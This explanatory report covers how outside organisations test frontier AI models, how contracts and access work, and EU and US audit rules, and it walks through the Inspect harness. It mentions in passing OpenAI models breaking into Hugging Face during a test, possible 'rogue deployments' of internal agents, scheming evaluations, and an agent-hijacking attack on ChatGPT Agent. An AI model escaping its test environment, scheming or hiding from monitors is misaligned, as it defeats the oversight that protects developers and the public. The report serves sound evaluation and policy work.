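# Outside tools and vendors in the safety testing of frontier AI models

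## Who tests frontier models from outside, and with what

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. A handful of companies, called developers, train these models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta.

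Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon, and for misconduct, such as lying or getting round a restriction. They do much of this testing themselves and use outside organisations for some of it, ranging from government institutes to nonprofits with a few dozen staff. A vendor is any outside organisation that supplies a developer with testing software, test content or testing services, paid or not. An outside organisation acts as an evaluator when it reaches its own findings about a model or its safeguards, and as an auditor when it checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. One organisation can fill all three roles in the same year.

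### Why a developer's own results are hard to check

A developer that releases a model usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Suppose the card gives the model a score of 20 per cent on a set of hacking exercises. The model may be bad at hacking, it may have the skill but have refused to use it, or it may have had one attempt at each exercise where a patient attacker would make fifty. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely settles such questions because it seldom gives the precise conditions of a test, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable result.

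Fuller system cards would help only up to a point. Developers withhold some details, such as how a chemical or biological attack might unfold, because publishing them would help attackers. Other details mean little to a reader without expert knowledge. Brundage and colleagues conclude that someone outside the company has to see the confidential material and report on it, roughly as a financial auditor examines a firm's books. They also see a conflict of interest, because the company that wants an early release decides how much caution is enough, and its managers can press a safety team to narrow a test or sign off too soon.

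The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, stresses that outside assessments complement rather than replace internal ones, since internal teams know their own systems in depth. Brundage and colleagues would not dispute this. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's own evaluator, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raises the more serious reservation that the science is too young for an independent test to certify any system as safe. On this view, such a test can show a system's abilities and weaknesses at one point in time and provide some check on the company's claims.

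### The basic terms and the main kinds of test

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms that press releases tend to mix up. An evaluation measures some property of a model or a company, such as how many of fifty hacking exercises the model solves. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. Assessment is the general word for either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment that assures outsiders that a claim is true or that a company meets a standard. For example, an auditor might check whether a developer ran every test that its own safety policy requires. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "assessment" more narrowly, defining third party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Under that definition, an assessment need not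 examine the company's own behavior.

UK AISI describes a fairly small set of testing methods. The cheapest is the automated question set, in which the model answers questions and a second model grades the answers using a marking scheme that experts wrote. In an agent evaluation, the model uses tools to work through a task with many steps. UK AISI often hides a "flag" on a target computer and scores the model on whether it finds the flag, an exercise known in security as capture the flag. In expert red teaming, experts in a field such as biology probe what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

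These methods trade breadth against depth. Automated tests take a few days and cover many subjects, but UK AISI advises against making strong claims from them alone. Red teaming gives a more tangible picture of a narrower area, and testers usually go through each scenario only once. Question sets best suit an older kind of product, the chatbot. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

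The tests an evaluator can run also depend on its access to the model. With black-box access, it can send inputs and read outputs, typically through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. With white-box access, it can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most evaluators had only black-box access.

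### Four things a developer can bring in

The word "external" in a system card can cover four quite different arrangements.

A developer can run outside software on its own machines. UK AISI wrote Inspect, a free harness, which is software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. Inspect is well made, but if a developer runs it internally, nobody at UK AISI sees the model or the score, so outsiders get no independent check.

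An outside organization can also supply the questions or tasks for a test, along with a way of scoring them. A fixed set of these is called a benchmark. Scale AI's research laboratory created one, Humanity's Last Exam, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Outside content stops a developer from writing its own easy exam, but the developer still chooses the settings, and the model may have met the questions in training. Good content can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws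 at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

In a third arrangement, the vendor provides testing as a service, and its staff run the tests in an environment they set up. Irregular, a security company, has run capture-the-flag evaluations this way on OpenAI's models. The developer gets specialist skill and avoids doing the work itself, but it depends on the vendor's precautions as well as its own. For example, OpenAI disclosed that a mistake in the set-up of one such test let its models reach the public internet.

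Another kind of outside testing is the independent assessment or audit, in which the outsider draws the conclusions and issues them under its own name. In October 2025 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach even the lowest step of their four-step scale of assurance.

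| What comes in | Example | Who runs it | Who sees the unreleased model | Who owns the result | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Inspect, from UK AISI | The developer | The developer only | The developer | The developer |
| Test content | Humanity's Last Exam, from Scale AI | The developer | The developer only | The developer | The developer |
| Vendor-run service | Capture-the-flag tests by Irregular | The vendor | The vendor's staff, usually through an API | Depends on the contract | The developer; the vendor if the contract allows |
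| Independent assessment or audit | Risk-report reviews by METR | The evaluator or auditor | Its staff, if the task calls for model access; some see internal documents too | The evaluator or auditor, for its own findings | The evaluator or auditor, within agreed limits on confidential material |

The table shows the usual pattern, but real contracts vary. Brundage and colleagues describe them as bespoke and confidential. Once a model is on sale, anybody can run a public benchmark on it and publish the score.

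The hardest distinction to draw from outside is between a service and an independent assessment, and the right to publish is a better guide than the label. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish results of pre-release testing, and that it had the final say on what went into its system cards. Anthropic's newer terms differ even between independent organisations. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its narrow reviews, while METR can publish without permission and Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information.

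### When outsiders can enter

During training, a developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints, and an outsider can test one of these before the company has a product to release. UK AISI suggested doing so when a model overtakes the best existing systems on general benchmarks. In July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in remarks reported by Axios that public release is no longer the barrier that matters, because a capable model with the wrong aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Days before the Axios report, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during a safety test. Outside work at this stage is still new. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 agreement under which researchers from Goodfire, a company that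 studies the inner workings of models, are to analyse OpenAI's models during training runs.

Internal use comes next, and for some models it is the only use. Developers use their newest systems for their own code and research, sometimes with wide permissions, while the public still has an older version. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a study of this internal use. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information such as how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could not have reached that conclusion from public products alone, because it depends on what the companies let the agents do.

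Most outside testing that relies on privileged access happens in the weeks before release. The evaluator receives a checkpoint through an API, runs its tests and reports back while the developer can still make changes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside groups early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidate. Evaluators care which one they test because a finding about an early checkpoint may no longer hold for the version customers get. Evaluators also complain of being rushed, and some told Axios that they now have days to test where they once had weeks.

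After release, testers can examine the whole product as attackers will encounter it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. A test of the model alone would be very unlikely to uncover these flaws, because they were in the product around it.

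A model needs to be tested again when it changes. UK AISI mentions new tools, such as web search, and further training as reasons to retest. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often make such changes without giving outsiders a chance to update their assessment, so nobody knows how long an old result stays valid.

### From GPT-4 to the pledges of September 2026

Outside testing of frontier models is only a few years old. In 2022, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group that became METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It began as ARC Evals, part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. In the first half of 2023, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. The group announced its independence that September and took its present name in December,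 according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications. By then, Britain had begun to build its own institute.

Little followed for a while, and in 2024 some people who work on AI safety complained that METR appeared to have had no special access to unreleased models since those two tests, though many in the field assumed it had standing access. The critics did not count the red teaming that developers already arranged, in which an expert might spend about ten hours with a model. By their rough estimate, an evaluation team had spent 10,000 hours building its tests. The complaint needed some qualification, because Google had given outside groups a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks that year and let them switch off its safety filters. It had also shared a model with UK AISI, though with little access.

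By 2025 outside testers appeared routinely in the system cards of some developers. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives two examples from o1. Apollo Research tested the model for scheming (covert action against the developer's intentions), and METR tested its ability to work on its own and to do AI research. For o3 the list had grown to five organisations, two of them government institutes. Evaluators had also begun to ask for more than API access. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, a set of questions that METR put to OpenAI. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, though it still relied on OpenAI to answer truthfully.

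Outside testing remained uneven. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported that it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined to name its testers. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming who did it. The developers had not promised much either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's safety policy as providing for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as providing for work with third parties "when available and feasible".

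The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in 2026 changed how AI companies discussed outside testing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to giving evaluators access to its workplace and systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them access similar to an employee's. METR had already tried such an embedded assessment at Anthropic in March. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

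### How large the field is

The organisations expected to do this work are small. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because commitments may take years to arrive, but the increase is still substantial. In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropic funders (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

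Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its growth probably comes more from businesses choosing between models than from fear of catastrophe. Larger firms have also started to enter the field. Anthropic announced in September that it would bring in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

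Frontier developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, according to CNBC. METR's $71 million is about a third of one per cent of $20 billion, the low end of that description. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its study of internal models alone covered four companies. Business Standard reports that Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, and that she worries the supply of people able to evaluate these systems is growing too slowly.

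## Deciding what to bring in: what developers gain and what they must do

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff could write a test. They could also pay biosecurity specialists to write one, download free testing software, or invite an independent evaluator to examine the model using the evaluator's own methods and report what it finds. Developers often combine these options. The right mix depends mostly on what the company lacks and on who has to believe the result.

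### Build, buy, download or invite

Building a test in-house makes sense when the test depends on knowledge that only the company has. Its engineers know how they trained the model, which tools the finished product will give it and where its behaviour surprised them. They can also revise a test overnight and keep confidential information inside the company. But machine-learning engineers rarely know which step in growing a virus stops beginners. If they build the test around the wrong step, a low score will falsely reassure them.

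Developers can buy expertise they lack. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation", in which an outsider designs tests or provides extra staff at busy times, for the developer's internal use. For example, a biosecurity specialist may spot a dangerous use of harmless-looking biology, and a professional hacker can judge whether a model's attack would work on a real target. The Forum adds that some subjects are so specialised or heavily classified that a developer may lack both the data and the people to test them. Outside help improves the test, but the developer still decides what the result means.

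Open-source software meets a smaller need. A harness such as UK AISI's Inspect saves a developer from writing its own, though the developer still has to find good questions elsewhere. The harness may also make results easier to compare, which matters because, as the Forum notes, evaluators currently structure their studies inconsistently.

A developer invites an independent evaluator when someone outside the company has to rely on the results. It then gives up control of the method and, under a good contract, of the conclusions. Companies may find this uncomfortable, but the results are valuable because of that independence. A developer that keeps the right to approve publication, as OpenAI did in 2025, gets the evaluator's expertise but only part of the credibility.

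Companies face a similar choice over audits of their own controls. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare an in-house audit team, an outside firm and a mixture of the two. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm but looks less independent. Gomez and colleagues consider the mixture most promising. An employee who reports to the board would run the audits and bring in outside specialists, giving each only the information the job requires.

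### What outside help is worth, and what it costs

OpenAI says one reason for outside testing is to protect against "self-confirmation". A team that has spent months on a model shares assumptions about it, and a second internal test will probably rest on the same ones. The Frontier Model Forum argues that confidence should rise when several independent groups reach similar conclusions by different methods. This seems right, but only if the methods differ. If a second group runs the same benchmark with the same settings and gets the same score, that mostly shows the first score was recorded correctly.

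There is some evidence that outsiders find problems insiders miss, such as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, described above. Charnock and colleagues also report that one METR researcher spent three weeks probing Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These two cases don't show how often this happens, because tests that find nothing attract less attention.

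Credibility is harder to value. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, interviewed Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, who thinks large customers could demand audits before they buy, insurers before they write a policy, and investors before they put in billions. If a developer sells shares to the public and an unaudited model later causes a disaster, shareholders might sue. In January 2026 these were mostly predictions. There was some commercial interest, since one specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, had already given money to AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote audits. However, both the insurer and AVERI would gain if audits became normal.

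Outside assessment also makes work for the developer's engineers, who have to set up access, explain internal systems and answer questions, often during their busiest weeks. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a named employee to coordinate the work, which should reduce this burden but not remove it. They also note that an outsider may find something improper and create legal trouble or bad press. Companies are less likely to publicise this risk, but for the public it is a reason to favour the assessment.

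Leaks are a more reasonable worry. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that even ordinary API access can reveal a lot. Researchers have used it to infer characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data and "distil" it, which means training a cheaper model on its answers. Every paying customer of a released model also has API access, so the extra risk from an evaluator comes from sharing early models, versions without safeguards and internal documents.

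Delay may matter most to a company racing its competitors. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model as the most costly kind and the most likely to delay a release. The findings of these audits also go out of date fastest, because attackers find new methods and developers change the model. Audits of company governance, which examine matters such as who may overrule a safety team, cost less and stay valid longer. A developer short of time may therefore prefer a governance audit, although it reveals little about whether a particular model is dangerous.

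Money alone won't always solve the problem, because few people have both technical skill and knowledge of auditing, and Kahn notes that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Brundage proposes a mixed team, perhaps with staff from an accounting firm, a security-testing company and a safety nonprofit, plus an academic. This sounds workable, but four employers would have to agree on one contract.

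### OpenAI's forms of outside testing

OpenAI describes three kinds of arrangements with outside parties. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about one of the model's abilities. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged such evaluations on long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. SecureBio, for example, contributed its Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI gave the biology and hacking testers versions of the model with and without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

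In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI tested a model and whether its evidence supports its conclusion. They don't need to rerun the tests.

The remaining form, which OpenAI calls subject-matter expert probing, collects the judgement of specialists. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios they had devised themselves. The experts used a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. They scored how much the answers would help someone like themselves and how much they would help a novice, and recorded where the model gave usable step-by-step help and where it only summarised. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model moved a motivated novice much closer to competent work.

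Expert probing can reveal problems that a fixed question set would miss, since a virologist can follow up on a suspicious answer. But the experts are estimating what a novice could do, and after years of training they may no longer notice the small practical details that a beginner would get wrong. An uplift study with novices measures that ability more directly, but it takes longer and costs more.

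OpenAI treats red teaming as separate from the expert panel's work. A red teamer tries to break a particular safeguard, while the panel judged the model's knowledge without safeguards in place.

### The gpt-oss review

The best-documented methodology review concerns gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI can't block dangerous requests or close accounts as it can with ChatGPT. Users can also fine-tune the models, meaning train them further on new material, so that they no longer refuse dangerous requests. A safety test of the models as released would therefore miss the main danger.

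OpenAI's own researchers carried out adversarial fine-tuning on gpt-oss, deliberately training it to gain harmful abilities so they could estimate the worst that a malicious group could achieve. They wanted to know whether such training could bring the model to the "High" level defined in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in areas such as biology or hacking.

An outside group could in principle have repeated the exercise, but OpenAI judged this impractical because the experiments needed large computing resources and skills that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. A small nonprofit with a weaker training set-up might well have failed to make the model dangerous, and that failure would have reflected the limits of its set-up more than the limits of gpt-oss.

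OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its method and results instead. Over several weeks, it gave them details of the fine-tuning and records of the model's test runs, and collected their structured recommendations. The assessors pointed out gaps relevant to the release decision, and OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process in response. It recorded in its research paper and the gpt-oss system card which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

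Other developers should publish a similar record of the advice they accept and reject. Companies often say that outside feedback "informed" their work, which readers can't check. A list like this lets other experts check whether the reason for each refusal holds up. It also makes it harder for a company to take the easy suggestions and quietly drop an expensive one. However, both the account of the process and the records the assessors worked from come from OpenAI. The review could improve the experiment and test the reasoning, but it could not independently show that the training had pushed the model as far as a skilled attacker would.

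A middle course was arguably possible. Fine-tuning was the resource-intensive step, and testing the resulting model takes far fewer resources. A developer could do the training itself, then let an evaluator run tests of the evaluator's choosing on the worst version through a secure connection. The evaluator would still depend on the developer to train the model competently and hard enough, but not to choose the questions. Security would need to be tight, because the model would have been made dangerous on purpose.

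### When a method review is enough

The Frontier Model Forum divides checks on a developer's own work into methodology reviews, replications and holistic reviews. In a methodology review, reviewers check whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, they might consider whether a capture-the-flag exercise shows real attacking skill or only a talent for puzzles, or whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or general knowledge of microbiology. Reviewers can do this from the documents, and the Forum advises bringing them in early, while the developer can still change the test's design.

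Reviewers who work only from documents can't find mistakes that happen when the test runs. If the method is sound but a software fault cuts off the model's answers halfway through, the score will be too low, and a reviewer who sees only the design and the final number will approve it. Reading the records of individual runs, as the gpt-oss assessors could, gives a better chance of catching this. Replication, in which the outsider runs the same test again, gives a better chance still. The Forum reports that replication often reveals errors in the original test, or shows that small changes in wording alter the result. Because it is expensive, assessors usually repeat only the results that are surprising, important to safety or close to a threshold.

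A holistic review covers the developer's whole argument, from the evidence to the decision to release the model. Reviewers look for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. They work from documents that describe how the developer meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how the safeguards work in practice.

A method review can be enough if the main doubt is about the design, the reviewers see the raw records, and an error would not change the decision. The Forum thinks a targeted check may be enough for a model far below any dangerous threshold, which seems right. A review is also better than a bad replication when outsiders lack the means to repeat an experiment. But a developer needs an independent test when the result is close to a threshold, or when its own staff may have failed to bring out an ability the model has, since a review will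 not reveal an attack that nobody tried. It also needs one if the people relying on the result have reason to doubt the developer's candour, because a reviewer sees only what the developer chose to write down.

### What the EU requires

In January 2026, Brundage told Kahn that nobody was forcing AI companies to work with outside experts. The European Union's AI Act was already a partial exception. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a way to meet those duties. Signing it is optional, and a company may show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers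 to enforce them began a year later and include demanding information or access to a model and ordering its recall.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to the company's own testing. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, and the risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Since evaluators must "conduct model evaluations", a review of method alone, like the one for gpt-oss, would probably not satisfy the clause.

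The Code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, on tests of general ability and of the risk in question, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception will help with smaller or cheaper versions of existing products, but rarely with flagship models, because companies build those to outperform earlier ones.

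A developer can also go ahead without an outside test if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. There are so few evaluators that failing to find one could become a common excuse. The developer must still allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the missing test in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

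The duty continues after release. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning text from either version. It must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants.

### What American law requires

Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

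The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, but the fee may not depend on the findings.

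The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that fails to have the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

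The Illinois auditor checks the company against its own published safety framework as well as the rest of the law's safety section. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act doesn't specify how many it must use or what they should test. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to have two outside biology tests before every major release, but could hardly find a breach if the company had promised outside tests "as appropriate". Since a developer can pay a penalty for breaking its own framework, cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

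Other American measures require less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that, as of July, neither California nor New York required independent audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California's governor signed two further bills on 9 September. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems against state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defines a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency has designated as having shown expertise. It could check compliance with the law or apply a more advanced safety standard. The bills may make it easier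 to find a competent auditor, but as described they don't require developers to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) notes that most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after signing, unless they set another date.

At the federal level there is a promise (the White House accord of 29 September 2026) and a proposal. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the accord's six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes it as legally unenforceable.

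The proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has sponsors from both parties, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent compliance audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the start within a year of enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees, but no further action by early September.

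| Measure and status | Who is bound | What they must obtain from outside | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: in force, optional | Signatories with a systemic-risk model on the EU market | Independent tests for each systemic risk, with two exceptions; free access for evaluators after release | Rules: 2 August 2025; enforcement: 2 August 2026 | Through the AI Act: measures include demands for information or access, and recall |
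| Illinois SB 315: signed 6 July 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Annual independent compliance audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed 9 September 2026 | Verification organisations and auditors | Nothing; the bills set up approved assessors and a register | 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule | None for going without an audit |
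| New York RAISE Act: enacted | Frontier developers | No independent audit | 1 January 2027 | None for going without an audit |
| White House accord: signed 29 September 2026 | The six signatories, by promise only | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | On signing | None |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925: in committee | Large frontier developers, if it passes | Annual independent compliance audit | Within a year of enactment, or 90 days after qualifying | None while it is a bill |

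### A worked example

An imaginary developer has revenue of $800 million in both 2026 and 2027. It has signed the EU Code, sells in Illinois and the EU, and plans to release a new flagship model on Monday 2 October 2028. The model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so it is above both thresholds.

Before releasing the flagship in Europe, the company needs independent tests of all four listed risks. The "similarly safe" exception won't apply because the flagship outscores the company's older models. One evaluator may cover several risks if it has the expertise, but a group that knows viruses is unlikely to be the best judge of political manipulation.

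The schedule is the harder problem. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If the company also runs a public call for 20 business days, the two periods take eight weeks, so the call has to open by 7 August. That date leaves no time to sign contracts or fix anything the tests reveal. If the company allows three weeks for contracts and three for fixes, it must start by 26 June. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so the call and the tests alone would take up about half of it. A developer that keeps agreements with several evaluators in place could skip the public call and save four weeks.

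Illinois also requires the company to hire an auditor in 2028. The company qualified in 2027 on its 2026 revenue, so its audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to have a safety framework starts on the same day, so an auditor who arrives in March will have only a few months of conduct under the framework to examine. If the company had first passed $500 million in revenue in 2028, it would have qualified at the start of 2029, and the audit duty would have begun around 1 April. The company must also disclose, when it releases the flagship, how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk.

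It would be safer for the company to use separate organisations for the outside testing and the audit. The Illinois rule on financial interests doesn't forbid using one for both, but that organisation would have to decide whether the outside tests, including some of its own, fulfilled the company's promises. If the company ignored the audit, the maximum first penalty of $1 million would be 0.125 per cent of its annual revenue, probably less than the cost of a short delay to the flagship.

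California and New York add no outside test or audit to this list. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the company may be able to use one audit for both Illinois and the federal government, because the Illinois law lets state officials accept compliance with a federal law whose audit requirements are at least as strict.

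## Connecting outside evaluation software to a developer's tests

A developer that runs outside testing software on its own model still has to decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and who grades its answers. These choices can raise or lower a score as much as switching to a different model.

### How a harness works

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops its free harness, Inspect, with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. According to the *Inspect* documentation, each evaluation has three main parts. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input, such as a question, and a target, which is the right answer or guidance for marking the model's answer. The solver produces the model's answer, either by sending the model the question once or by running an agent that works through many steps. The scorer marks the answer against the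 target.

Inspect's documentation includes a capture-the-flag exercise as an example. Inspect gives the model a description of the challenge and copies the challenge files into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model's commands can't damage the tester's computer. The model reasons about the problem and generates a command, which Inspect runs in the sandbox before returning the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer, and the scorer checks whether it contains the flag. The model has three attempts and a limit of 30 messages. Inspect logs the whole exchange, and the UK AI Security Institute has set the default log location to a folder on the tester's own machine.

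The limits on attempts and messages both affect the score. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of finding the flag on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance over three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. A tight message limit can lower the score because a slow but capable model runs out of messages. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) used Inspect to run Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. They set no limit on messages or submissions and allowed each run 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Two honest developers could use these two set-ups on the same challenges and publish very different scores.

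A computer can easily check for a flag, but free-form answers are harder to mark. For example, "2x+3" and "3+2x" are the same answer but don't match as text. Testers usually have a second model, called the judge, mark such answers. Inspect uses the model under test as the judge unless the tester chooses another. This is convenient but unwise for important results, because judges sometimes favour their own answers or those of similar models, according to research cited by Dubois and colleagues.

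A model's scaffolding is the software around it, including its tools, prompts and error handling. Weak scaffolding can make a capable model look incapable. For example, if the sandbox lacks a standard hacking tool, the model's commands fail and its score drops. Scaffolding can also inflate a score if engineers tune it on the test questions, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. Inspect can also run finished coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which lets a developer test its model inside the product that customers use.

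Harnesses also have bugs. The UK AI Security Institute's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for an output cap that had been cutting off long answers from Google's Gemini models. Another fix is for "unrecognised" Claude models that failed when an agent's tools changed. That bug would probably have affected unreleased models most, since a harness is least likely to recognise them. A developer comparing a new model with an old one should run both on the same version of the harness, rather than take the old model's score from last year's system card.

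### Who uses Inspect

The clearest evidence that Inspect is used comes from evaluators. UK AISI writes its own tests in Inspect, and CAISI uses it as its framework for running evaluations, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. METR's *Running Scout Scans* describes Hawk, a system METR built to run Inspect evaluations on a large scale.

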